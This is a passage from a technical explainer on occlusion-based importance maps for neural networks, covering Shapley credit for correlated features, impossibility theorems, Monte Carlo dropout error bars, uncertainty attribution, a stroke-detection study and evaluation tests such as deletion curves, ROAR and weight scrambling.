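The result is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for OR, $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for AND and $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$ for the network without interaction. A negative score indicates that the parts are redundant, and a positive one that they work in combination. The score depends on the output scale. In the earlier example with a logit of $-2$, the interaction is 0 in logits but $-0.79$ in probability.

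A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs, which is manageable for one image. The overlapping map with 625 positions has 195,000 pairs. Masking pairs can also miss redundancy among three or more parts. If any one of three parts is enough, masking any two still leaves the output at 1, so all single scores and pairwise interactions are 0. Testing every group of three in the 49-patch grid takes another 18,424 passes, and larger groups soon become impractical.

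A user who suspects that a particular part is redundant can instead keep it masked while making a second occlusion map of the rest. If the front wheel of a car scores 0 at first, but the back wheel scores 1 once the front wheel is hidden, either wheel was enough for the classification. This only doubles the computation, but it finds redundancy only with the part the user chose to hide.

### Credit for correlated parts

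Plain occlusion and Shapley values can also disagree about a part that the network ignores but that predicts a part it uses. For example, a bank's model might ignore an applicant's ethnicity but use their postcode, which is correlated with it. Plain occlusion always gives the ignored part a score of 0, whatever the replacement, because changing that part alone doesn't change the output. Shapley values can give it a nonzero score if the calculation uses conditional values, which fill in missing parts based on the visible ones.

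*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a simple case with two features that are each 0 or 1 equally often. The output is $x_1$, and $x_2$ matches $x_1$ with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9 and both features are 1, the average outputs are as follows:

| Visible features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
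| Only $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal values, which ignore the correlation, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. With conditional values, $x_2$ gets $\frac{1}{2}\left[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\right] = 0.2$ and $x_1$ gets 0.3. The model doesn't use $x_2$, but $x_2$ gets credit because it helps predict $x_1$ when $x_1$ is missing. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* calls this misleading.

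Chen and colleagues argue that both versions are legitimate, but for different purposes. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to. Conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a biologist looking for genes related to a disease, whether or not a particular model used them. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice.

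For the loan case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict defaults on a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average in order of rank, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This result is almost guaranteed because in a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when someone sets the feature to its average. So the test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but not that an applicant could follow the advice in real life, where changing one feature may change others.

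For the biological case, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights more evenly over correlated features, also made the marginal values reflect the correlations better.

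Conditional values may also help to detect indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit because the model didn't use it, but conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with the other features. The same calculation could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods, as a classic example of using a proxy for such a feature. However, Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

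*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) objects to the labels and argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It still prefers marginal values in court and conditional ones in a hospital. The objection is reasonable because conditional values do depend on the model's outputs. But in the two-feature example, changing $x_2$ alone can't affect the output, so its conditional value of 0.2 can't describe what the model uses. Marginal values are better for finding that out, even though computing them involves unrealistic inputs.

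Even a part the model uses may by itself reveal nothing about the correct answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from other features. For example, a network might estimate a fruit's ripeness by subtracting the brightness of the background from the brightness of the fruit, to correct for the lighting. Background brightness is unrelated to ripeness, but masking the background changes the output, so occlusion gives it importance. That score is faithful, since the network uses the background, but it would be wrong to conclude that the background shows whether fruit is ripe. The paper lists both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

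### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near the input. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, which is the input with everything replaced. It is linear if adding the outputs of two models also adds their scores.

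Suppose two networks, P and Q, each take a single feature, whose value is 1 and whose replacement value is 0. P's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range and continues to rise at the same rate. Q's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at a feature value of 0.8, then falls steadily, passing 1 at a feature value of 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both networks. But increasing the feature to 1.1 raises P's output to 1.1 and lowers Q's to 0.9. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

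The theorem covers questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would improve an applicant's result, or whether the output is insensitive to a feature near its present value. It is a worst-case result, so scores may still be informative about the networks that people train. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, but the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* inaccurately summarises it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

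Plain occlusion is linear if the output is a logit, but it isn't complete, since its scores sum to 0 in the OR network and 2 in the AND network. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover occlusion, but the argument still applies to questions about small changes. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, occlusion and SHAP give identical scores if they use the same baseline. P and Q are such models, and occlusion also gives both a score of 1.

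An occlusion score still directly measures how replacing a particular part with a particular value changes the output. To answer other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. In the example, one more run with the feature at 1.1 is enough to tell P from Q.

A second theorem does cover plain occlusion. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients, all fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around an input. The methods differ in which changes to the input they consider and how they measure error. Occlusion considers only masks that cover one part. The paper proves that if an explanation fits well for one set of changes, its error on some other set is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs.

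For the AND network, the occlusion scores predict the output exactly when only one part is masked. When both are masked, subtracting the two scores of 1 from the original output predicts $-1$, while the true output is 0. Other scores could reduce the largest error, but no linear model can bring it below 0.25 across all four rows of the table. The theorem places no limit on the explanation if the network is linear. Otherwise, it means that nobody can call an explanation the best without specifying the input changes whose effects it should predict.

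*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a limit on feature rankings across retrained networks that applies to any explanation method, including occlusion. When equally good networks rely on different correlated features, a single ranking can be faithful to all of them only if it leaves some pairs of features unordered. The difference between models can be extreme, since a Lasso that drops one of two correlated features can make the ratio of their importance infinite. However, the theorem doesn't rule out an occlusion map that is faithful to one particular network.

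## What do the two methods show when combined?

People combine Monte Carlo dropout with importance maps either to measure how much a map changes between dropout passes, which gives every importance score an error bar, or to find the parts of an input that make the model uncertain. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) call the spread of the scores explanation uncertainty, and distinguish measuring it from explaining why a prediction is uncertain.

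### An importance map with error bars

To measure explanation uncertainty with occlusion, a practitioner makes a complete importance map for each dropout mask:

1. Draw one dropout mask for every dropout layer and keep these masks fixed.
2. Run the full input and every masked version of it through the resulting thinned network.
3. Subtract each masked output from the full output to get one importance map.
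4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with fresh dropout masks until there are $T$ maps.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each part's scores over the $T$ maps.

If $f_t$ is the thinned network's output for the chosen class in pass $t$, the score of part $i$ in that pass, its mean and its spread are

$$R_{t,i} = f_t(x) - f_t(x_{\setminus i}), \qquad \bar R_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{t,i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_{t,i}-\bar R_i\right)^2}$$

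*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) uses the same mean and standard deviation for deep ensembles, where $t$ counts separately trained networks instead of dropout passes.

For the earlier photograph of a dog on grass, the result might be as follows:

| Masked part | Mean score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Ear | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Grass | −0.03 | 0.04 |

All the thinned networks depend heavily on the face. Some also depend heavily on the ear, while others hardly use it, which a single map can't show. The grass has a mean score so close to zero that the sign of its score changes from one dropout mask to another. With 50 passes, the standard error of the ear's mean score is $0.15/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.02$.

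The mean map adds little. Averaging the $T$ maps gives the same scores as computing one occlusion map from the averaged probabilities, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for gradients, integrated gradients and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The equality for occlusion doesn't generally hold if the scores are in log-odds, because log-odds are a nonlinear function of probability. The spread across the maps does add information, because the averaged probabilities don't determine it.

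### The same dropout mask for both inputs

Step 2 uses one thinned network for the full input and all its masked versions. If the dropout mask changed in between, the score would compare two different networks, and part of the difference would have nothing to do with the masked part. If the two outputs have spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, their difference has a spread of

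$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose both spreads are 0.10. With shared dropout masks the correlation might be 0.9, because a dropout mask that raises one output usually raises the other. The score then has a spread of $\sqrt{0.01+0.01-0.018} = 0.045$. With independent dropout masks the correlation is 0 and the spread is 0.14, about three times as large.

For example, three thinned networks might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the full image, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the masked image. Masking lowers the probability by 0.3 in every network, so the score has no spread, even though the prediction itself is quite uncertain. Pairing the outputs at random could give scores of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The problem is worst for a part of the image that none of the networks uses. With shared dropout masks, its score is exactly 0 in every pass. With independent masks,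 its score would still have a spread of 0.14 in the earlier example, which would make an irrelevant corner of the image look as if it might matter.

Common software draws a separate dropout mask for each image in a batch, so a user who puts the full image and its 625 occluded versions into one batch gets outputs from 626 different thinned networks. The user can avoid this by drawing one dropout mask and applying it to the whole batch, or by running the images one at a time and resetting the random seed before each.

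The earlier occlusion map with 625 patch positions needs 626 passes, so 50 dropout masks require $626 \times 50 = 31{,}300$ passes. At the speed Samek and colleagues reached with VGG-16, that takes about 77 seconds per image instead of 1.5 for a single map. But VGG-16 normally has dropout only in its final, fully connected layers, which account for less than 1% of its calculations. If the user stores the output of the earlier layers for each of the 626 inputs, 50 maps take less than twice as long as one. As with GoogLeNet, however, error bars from dropout in these final layers leave out uncertainty about the features extracted by the earlier layers.

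### Evidence from other importance methods

Most of the evidence here comes from three studies that used explanation methods other than occlusion. Fischer and Schneider used layer-wise relevance propagation, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used two gradient methods and LIME, and Bykov and colleagues used relevance propagation and gradient methods. Their results suggest how explanation uncertainty behaves in general, but the spread could be larger or smaller for occlusion.

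*On Feature Relevance Uncertainty* (Fischer and Schneider, 2020) introduced Monte Carlo Relevance Propagation. Each pass runs the image forward through the network with some units dropped, then distributes the output score backwards as relevance. Both directions use the same dropout mask, so a dropped unit neither receives nor passes on relevance. Fischer and Schneider made 100 passes through VGG-16, with a dropout rate of 0.5, for pictures of cats, dogs, birds and spiders.

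The mean relevance was highest on the animals' heads and faces, while the spread was high on legs, lower bodies and plumage. Fischer and Schneider suggest that the network is unsure about features that related animals share. This is plausible, since it is harder to tell a dog's breed from its leg than from its face. However, they rescaled every map to between 0 and 1 before calculating the spread, which could produce the same pattern. For example, if a face has a relevance of 8 in one pass and 4 in the next, while a leg has 2 and the background has 0 in both, only the face varies. After rescaling, the face scores 1 both times and the leg scores 0.25 and then 0.5, so all the variation is now on the leg.

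They also propose two ways to combine the mean and the spread. Dividing the mean by the spread picks out parts that are consistently relevant. Multiplying them gives "confusion", which should pick out parts that seem important but are uncertain. In the dog example, the ratio is 15 for the face and 1.3 for the ear, which makes sense. But the face also has a higher confusion score than the ear (0.038 versus 0.030), although its spread is only a third as large. A high confusion score can therefore simply reflect a high mean.

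Fischer and Schneider argue that a confident prediction should not come with high relevance uncertainty, so finding both might reveal false confidence. Redundant evidence can also produce this combination, without any false confidence. Suppose either of two parts of an image is enough for the correct class, and each dropout mask disables the units that respond to one part. Every thinned network still outputs 1 for the full image, so the prediction has no spread. But each part's relevance is 1 in some passes and 0 in others, which gives a spread of 0.5 if the two cases are equally common.

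Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combined four ways of sampling networks, including dropout and deep ensembles, with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only the positive signals passing back to the input. They tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a collection of facial expressions. They also used a table of California house prices, with LIME in place of integrated gradients. They concluded from example maps that guided backpropagation gives explanations with low uncertainty and works well with any of the four sampling methods.

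A smaller spread doesn't make a map more faithful, though. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also deleted or restored pixels in order of importance and recorded the score of the predicted class. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for dropout, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Map that sets the order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.32 | 0.55 |
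| Guided backpropagation, spread | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, spread | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Guided backpropagation did better on deletion and integrated gradients on insertion, so the smaller spread did not come with a clear advantage. Ranking the pixels by spread also worked about as well as ranking them by mean. Apparently, the pixels with the largest spread were often the most important. If so, a map of the spread partly repeats the map of the mean.

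Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's coefficient of variation, the spread divided by the mean, corrects for this but is unstable when the mean is near zero. A part with a mean score of 0.001 and a spread of 0.01 has a coefficient of 10, while the dog's ear has 0.75. The first part therefore looks far more uncertain than the ear, although it hardly mattered in any pass. Showing the mean and the spread separately is safer.

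### Percentiles and clusters

Bykov and colleagues treat the maps from all passes as a distribution of explanations and summarise it with percentiles. Their Intersection map takes the 5th percentile of each pixel's scores, so a pixel gets a high value only if about 95% of the sampled networks give it at least that score. Their Union map takes the 95th percentile, so high scores from about 5% of the networks are enough.

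To test these maps, they pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit was useful for classification. They used 10,000 images and sampled 100 maps for each, then measured how well the scores separated the digit's pixels from the background. With dropout, the AUROC was 0.53 for the ordinary map, 0.86 for Union and 0.17 for Intersection. The last two are almost equally far from 0.5, which suggests that the average scores hardly differed between the digit and the background, but the digit's scores varied more across the 100 maps. Greater variation raises the 95th percentile and lowers the 5th. If so, Union separated the digit from the background mainly because of this variation between networks.

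Intersection did better on a different measure, the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit. Its share was 99%, compared with 92% for the ordinary map and 87% for Union. However, it marked few pixels as positive and left much of the digit unmarked.

Bykov and colleagues compared the maps with cancer cells that experts had marked on microscope images of lung cancer. They used VGG-16 with an extra dropout layer among the convolutional layers, so this spread did include some uncertainty about features. The AUROC was 0.65 for the ordinary map, 0.61 for Intersection and 0.72 for Union. They suggest Union for screening, where overlooking a small tumour is a serious error, and Intersection for directing a pathologist to the most reliable evidence. But the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across images, so Union's advantage may be hard to notice in a single case. Both tests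 also measure whether a map covers the right object, but the network may not have used that object.

Averaging the maps can also hide distinct patterns. Bykov and colleagues clustered the gradient maps that a dropout network produced for one picture of trousers and found seven groups. If half of the thinned networks depended on the left leg and half on the right, the average map would give both legs a moderate score, even though no network used both. Bykov and colleagues warn that the clusters depend on how the networks were sampled and may not correspond to separate peaks of the true posterior.

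### When dropout breaks the map

Gradient-based maps can fail when dropout is on. In *Towards greater neuroimaging classification transparency via the integration of explainability methods*, Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2023) combined dropout with gradients and with layer-wise relevance propagation, in networks they trained on brain scans from 151 people with schizophrenia and 160 healthy people. For most splits of the data, up to about 10% of passes returned no valid importance values for any feature, but the share reached 50% in some cases with relevance propagation.

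Ellis and colleagues are not certain of the cause, but suspect that dropout sometimes disabled so many units that no path remained from the output back to the input. Occlusion should still work in this case because it needs only outputs. Without a path, the output would be the same with or without a part of the input, so that part would score 0 in that pass.

For many participants, Ellis and colleagues also found significant differences between the ordinary map and the average over passes. They infer that a clinician who sees a dropout-based confidence estimate should also see an explanation averaged over the same passes. This recommendation is sensible, but the significance tests are weak evidence that the maps differed much, because with the 1,000 passes they describe, a difference of less than a tenth of the spread across passes can be significant.

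### Errors that all passes share

Thinned networks can agree on a score because they rely on the same misleading feature. Bykov and colleagues examined a version of VGG-16 that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark that was common in the training pictures of horses. The watermark was highly relevant in at least 95% of the sampled networks. This agreement helps a developer by showing that the dependence is systematic and not an accident of one map. But a user who took a narrow spread of scores as a sign of sound reasoning would trust the watermark most.

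A bad replacement value can also produce a narrow spread around a wrong score. Suppose a black patch lowers the probability of "dog" by about 0.20 in every thinned network, wherever it is placed. An irrelevant region then has a mean score of about 0.20, perhaps with a spread of 0.02. After 50 passes, the standard error is about 0.003, so the score is about 70 standard errors from zero. If missingness bias adds the same amount $b_i$ to the score of part $i$ in every pass, the mean rises by $b_i$ and the spread doesn't change.

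One partial remedy is to repeat the calculation with different replacement values. If four colours give the region mean scores of 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the average is 0.10 and the spread between colours is 0.07, more than three times the spread between dropout passes. The user can report both spreads. But if all four colours distort the output in the same direction, even the wider range doesn't include the correct score of 0.

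Redundancy can mislead in the same way. If every thinned network behaves like the earlier OR network, the map is blank in every pass and so doesn't vary between passes. Dropout passes also can't show how the map would change after retraining, and Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining can change occlusion maps a lot. Making one map for each member of a deep ensemble would include this variation.

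### CXPlain

*CXPlain* (2019) takes a different route to error bars. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second model to predict the importance of each part. Training several such models on resampled data then gives a range for every score. The scores that the second model learns to predict come from masking, but they measure the change in the classifier's error instead of its output:

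$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_{\setminus i})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. If masking the dog's face lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.15, the logarithmic loss rises from 0.11 to 1.90, so the face scores 1.79. If the correct label were instead "sheep", the only other class, the loss would fall from 2.30 to 0.16 and the face would score −2.14. An ordinary occlusion score for "dog" is 0.75 in both cases. CXPlain's target therefore measures whether a part helps the classifier predict the correct label, and calculating it requires correct labels.

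CXPlain's error bars reflect how well the second model can predict the importance scores, whereas dropout error bars reflect disagreement between versions of the classifier. For an unusual image, CXPlain's error bars might be wide even though a direct occlusion map would give the same scores every time. They also can't correct for an unsuitable replacement value, because that value would distort the scores the second model learns from.

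### Which parts make the model uncertain?

To explain the uncertainty of a prediction, one can apply occlusion to an uncertainty measure instead of a class probability. The user masks a part and records the change in predictive entropy:

$$\Delta H_i = H(x_{\setminus i}) - H(x)$$

If masking a part of the input raises the entropy, that part was making the network more certain. If the entropy falls, the part was adding to the uncertainty, for example by supporting a competing class. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog" for a photograph of both animals, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Masking the dog raises the probability of "cat" to 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits, a change of −0.71 bits, so the dog was a source of the uncertainty. A fall can also be an artefact if the mask itself looks like strong evidence for some class.

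A change in entropy cannot replace an ordinary importance score, because it can be zero even when the masked part decided the classification. If masking a part lowers the probability of one of two classes from 0.9 to 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits before and after, so $\Delta H_i$ is 0.

With dropout on, the user can also record how mutual information changes when a part of the input is occluded, to see whether that part causes disagreement between passes. The table continues the earlier example of input B, whose four passes give contradictory outputs.

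| Masked part | Class-1 probability in four passes | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99, 0.01, 0.98, 0.02 | 1 bit | 0.89 bits |
| Part 1 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| Part 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Masking either part removes the disagreement, so both parts caused it. Without part 1 the networks agree on class 1, while without part 2 they agree that both classes are equally likely. Judging by the predictive entropy alone, part 2 would seem to have had no effect. These scores need no extra computation if the user has already made 50 occlusion maps and saved the probabilities of all classes, since they use the same 31,300 passes.

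Several researchers have attributed uncertainty to parts of the input. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) notes that popular resampling and gradient methods need little adaptation to do this. Bykov and colleagues mention a 2018 thesis by Lucy Chai, whose method works for any model and shows how much each feature contributes to total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values to divide the entropy among the features. As with class probabilities, Shapley values give credit to redundant parts that masking one part at a time would miss.

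*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) is closer to occlusion. It estimates what the classifier would output without each region of an image and makes two maps. One shows evidence for and against a chosen class, and the other shows each region's information gain without reference to a class. Information gain usually means the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the region, which can be large even when entropy doesn't change. With two classes, if removing a region lowers the probability of one class from 0.9 to 0.1, the information gain is 2.5 bits but the entropy stays the same. The information-gain map therefore shows which regions change the prediction, but not whether they make it more or less certain.

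Oriented, modified integrated gradients (OMIG) looks for small changes to an image that would make the network more certain. Starting from the original image $x_0$, it repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy fastest:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l - \epsilon\, g(x_l)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the entropy, rescaled to a standard length, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The total change after the last step is the importance map, which OMIG averages over several noisy copies of the image to smooth it. Unlike occlusion, OMIG can strengthen content as well as weaken it. If a faint ear makes a dog hard to recognise, OMIG might highlight the ear because sharpening it would help, whereas masking it could make the network even less certain.

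In tests on four image datasets, changing images according to OMIG's maps lowered the entropy more consistently than using maps from five other gradient methods. This is expected, since only OMIG was designed to lower the entropy. OMIG uses the entropy of a single prediction, so it can't distinguish ambiguity from disagreement between dropout passes.

### A clinical test

Several medical studies combine uncertainty estimates with importance maps. *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) proposes showing surgeons the mean importance map over dropout passes, along with the variance at each pixel as a map of risk. A 2025 study by Brändli and colleagues, cited in *TrustNet* (Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues, 2026), did use occlusion, along with Grad-CAM, on data from 407 stroke patients, but it took its uncertainty estimates from deep ensembles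 instead of dropout.

Inamdar and colleagues combined dropout with Grad-CAM to detect strokes in CT scans of the brain. Their system makes 20 passes per image with a dropout rate of 0.01 and withholds the prediction if the entropy is above a threshold, so that an expert can examine the scan. Inamdar and colleagues had noticed that the Grad-CAM map was often bright across the whole image when the network was wrong, so a further step reverses some predictions whose maps have too high an average brightness.

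In the test that kept each patient's images in only one part of the data, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 88.5% to 94.7%. The published figures imply that it withheld 34 of 297 images, of which 20 were errors and 14 were correct. Entropy was clearly informative, since 59% of the withheld predictions were wrong, compared with 11% of all predictions. But 14 missed strokes remained, and much of the gain came from answering fewer cases. Thuy and Benoit also measure classification quality, which counts both the correct predictions the system keeps and the wrong ones it withholds. The filter raised this by only about 2 percentage points, to 90.6%.

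The map step changed nothing in this test. It corrected one prediction in another test, which did not separate the data by patient, and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 98.3% on a public dataset. However, Inamdar and colleagues describe applying the rule only to misclassified images, which requires knowing the correct diagnosis. If a hospital applied it to every scan, it would also reverse some correct predictions. The brightness threshold is the lower of the maximum for correctly classified strokes and the maximum for correctly classified healthy scans, so in the data used to set the threshold, at least one correct prediction of each kind reaches it.

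The study supports using entropy to select scans for review, but doesn't show that the maps can be used to correct diagnoses. Even the evidence for using entropy this way comes from only 20 test patients, and the reported specificity of 100% is based on the four who were healthy. Inamdar and colleagues also compared the maps with dropout on and off and found them consistently very similar, which they attribute to the similar anatomy in all brain scans. A simpler explanation may be that a dropout rate of 0.01 switches off only one unit in a hundred, which would leave most maps nearly unchanged whatever they showed.

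## How can an importance map be checked?

Inamdar and colleagues could compare their system's predictions with known diagnoses, and researchers can test a network's calibration in a similar way, but there is rarely a correct importance map to compare with. Researchers often use a box that a person has drawn around the object instead. In the pointing game, a map earns a point if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that such tests confuse faithfulness with plausibility. A map that correctly marks the watermark in the earlier horse example would earn no point. A map can also earn a point by chance: if the box covers 60% of the image, a randomly chosen pixel lies inside it 60% of the time.

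Other tests change the input, the training data or the network. They don't depend on what a person expects to see, but each can pass an unfaithful map or fail a faithful one.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the output changes as the user masks more of the input at each step, from the highest-scoring part to the lowest. A smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

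Suppose the photograph of the dog has four parts, with occlusion scores of 0.75 for the face, 0.20 for the ear, 0.05 for the body and −0.03 for the grass. The table shows the probability of "dog" as the user masks more of these parts.

| Parts masked | Highest score first | Lowest score first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

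Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area for the map's own order is

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.90}{2}+0.15+0.08+0.04+\frac{0.02}{2}\right) = 0.18$$

For the reverse order it is 0.71. The right-hand column, read from the bottom up, is also the map's insertion curve, because it starts with everything masked and restores the face first. The two tests therefore overlap, although people often use different replacement values for them.

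An area of 0.18 means little unless it is compared with the area from masking in random order. If masking any tenth of an image ruins the prediction, every map gets a small area. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) raised the similar objection that the output may fall because the masked input is unlike the training data, rather than because the masked parts were important.

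For occlusion maps, the test is also partly circular. The top-ranked patch in an occlusion map is the one whose masking lowers the output most, so no other map can have a lower first point on the deletion curve if the test uses the same patches and replacement value. If black patches distort predictions when they cover brain tissue, occlusion will rank brain tissue highly, and deleting it with black patches will lower the output quickly. The map then gets a good score because the test repeats the map's error. A different replacement value makes the deletion test more independent of the map, though both values may distort the output in similar ways.

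The later points on the deletion curve do test something new, because a basic occlusion map never masks several parts together. Suppose an image has ten parts, and either of two particular parts is enough to produce the full output of 1. Masking any single part changes nothing, so all ten get an occlusion score of 0 and their order is arbitrary. The output then drops only after 7.3 parts have been masked, on average, compared with two if the relevant parts were ranked first. A poor deletion curve can therefore reveal redundancy that the map missed.

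Deletion and insertion depend only on how a map ranks the parts, but a measure called infidelity also depends on the size of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict when parts are masked and the actual change. The choice of masks can determine which method has the lower infidelity. In the earlier AND network, occlusion gives both parts a score of 1 and Shapley values give both 0.5. If the test masks one part at a time, the infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for Shapley values. If it also masks both parts together, and all three masks count equally, the infidelity is 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for Shapley values.

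### Sufficiency scores

A sufficiency score measures how much of the output remains when only the top-ranked parts are visible. If $x_{\text{top}}$ is the input with everything else masked, the score is

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\text{top}})$$

and lower is better. In the dog example, the face alone gives a score of $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$, and the face and ear together give 0.05. A low score shows that the selected parts are enough to keep the prediction, but not that the network needs them. In the OR network, either part alone has a perfect score of 0.

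Because this test masks most of the input, missingness bias can badly distort its results. The classifier that Sridhar and colleagues trained on brain scans shifts towards "healthy" under masking. Suppose a similar classifier gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95 for a clean scan and 0.93 for a completely black image. If the probability also stays near 0.93 for partly masked scans, any selection of parts gets an excellent score of about 0.02, even one that contains only background. Running the network once with everything masked reveals this problem.

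### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. It has four steps:

1. Make an importance map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Mask the highest-scoring share of each image, such as 10% or 50%.
3. Train a new network on the masked training images and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
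4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random masks and compare the accuracies.

If the map marks important content, masking that content should reduce accuracy more than random masking does. The new network was trained on masked images, so the unfamiliarity of the masks alone is unlikely to explain a drop.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests and gives the computation it requires as its main limitation. At the earlier speed of 1.5 seconds per occlusion map, mapping 50,000 training images would take about 21 hours before any retraining. A more basic problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one the maps explain. If the original network recognises healthy patients by a hospital's tag, a faithful map marks the tag. Once the tag is removed, the retrained network may learn to use the lungs and be almost as accurate. Random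 masks that hide parts of the lungs could lower accuracy more, so the faithful map would fail the test.

ROAR tests whether the marked regions contain information about the label that the rest of the image lacks. This is useful to someone studying the data, but the original network may use different information.

The masks can also reveal the label. If they fall at the top of cat pictures and at the bottom of dog pictures, the new network can classify the pictures by mask position. Accuracy then stays high, so a faithful map can look bad. The reverse test, keep and retrain (KAR), leaves only the top-ranked parts visible and counts high accuracy in the map's favor, so the same leak can make a worthless map look good.

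### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that changes the network instead of the input. The user replaces the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time while the others stay intact or in progressively more layers, and makes a new map after each replacement. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't reflect what the network learned. In a related check, the user trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the normally trained network.

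Guided backpropagation failed both checks in the published results collected in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro had praised it for its low explanation uncertainty, so a map can vary little between dropout passes and still be insensitive to the trained weights. Passing is weak evidence, however, because a program that drew a new random map every time would also pass, since its maps would change after scrambling. It therefore helps to check first that repeated maps of the same network agree.

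The collected results do not include occlusion, and they have blank entries for LIME, SHAP and RISE (which averages the outputs for many random masks). In principle, occlusion should do well. Its scores depend only on the network's outputs, so they must change if scrambling the weights changes how those outputs respond to the masks.

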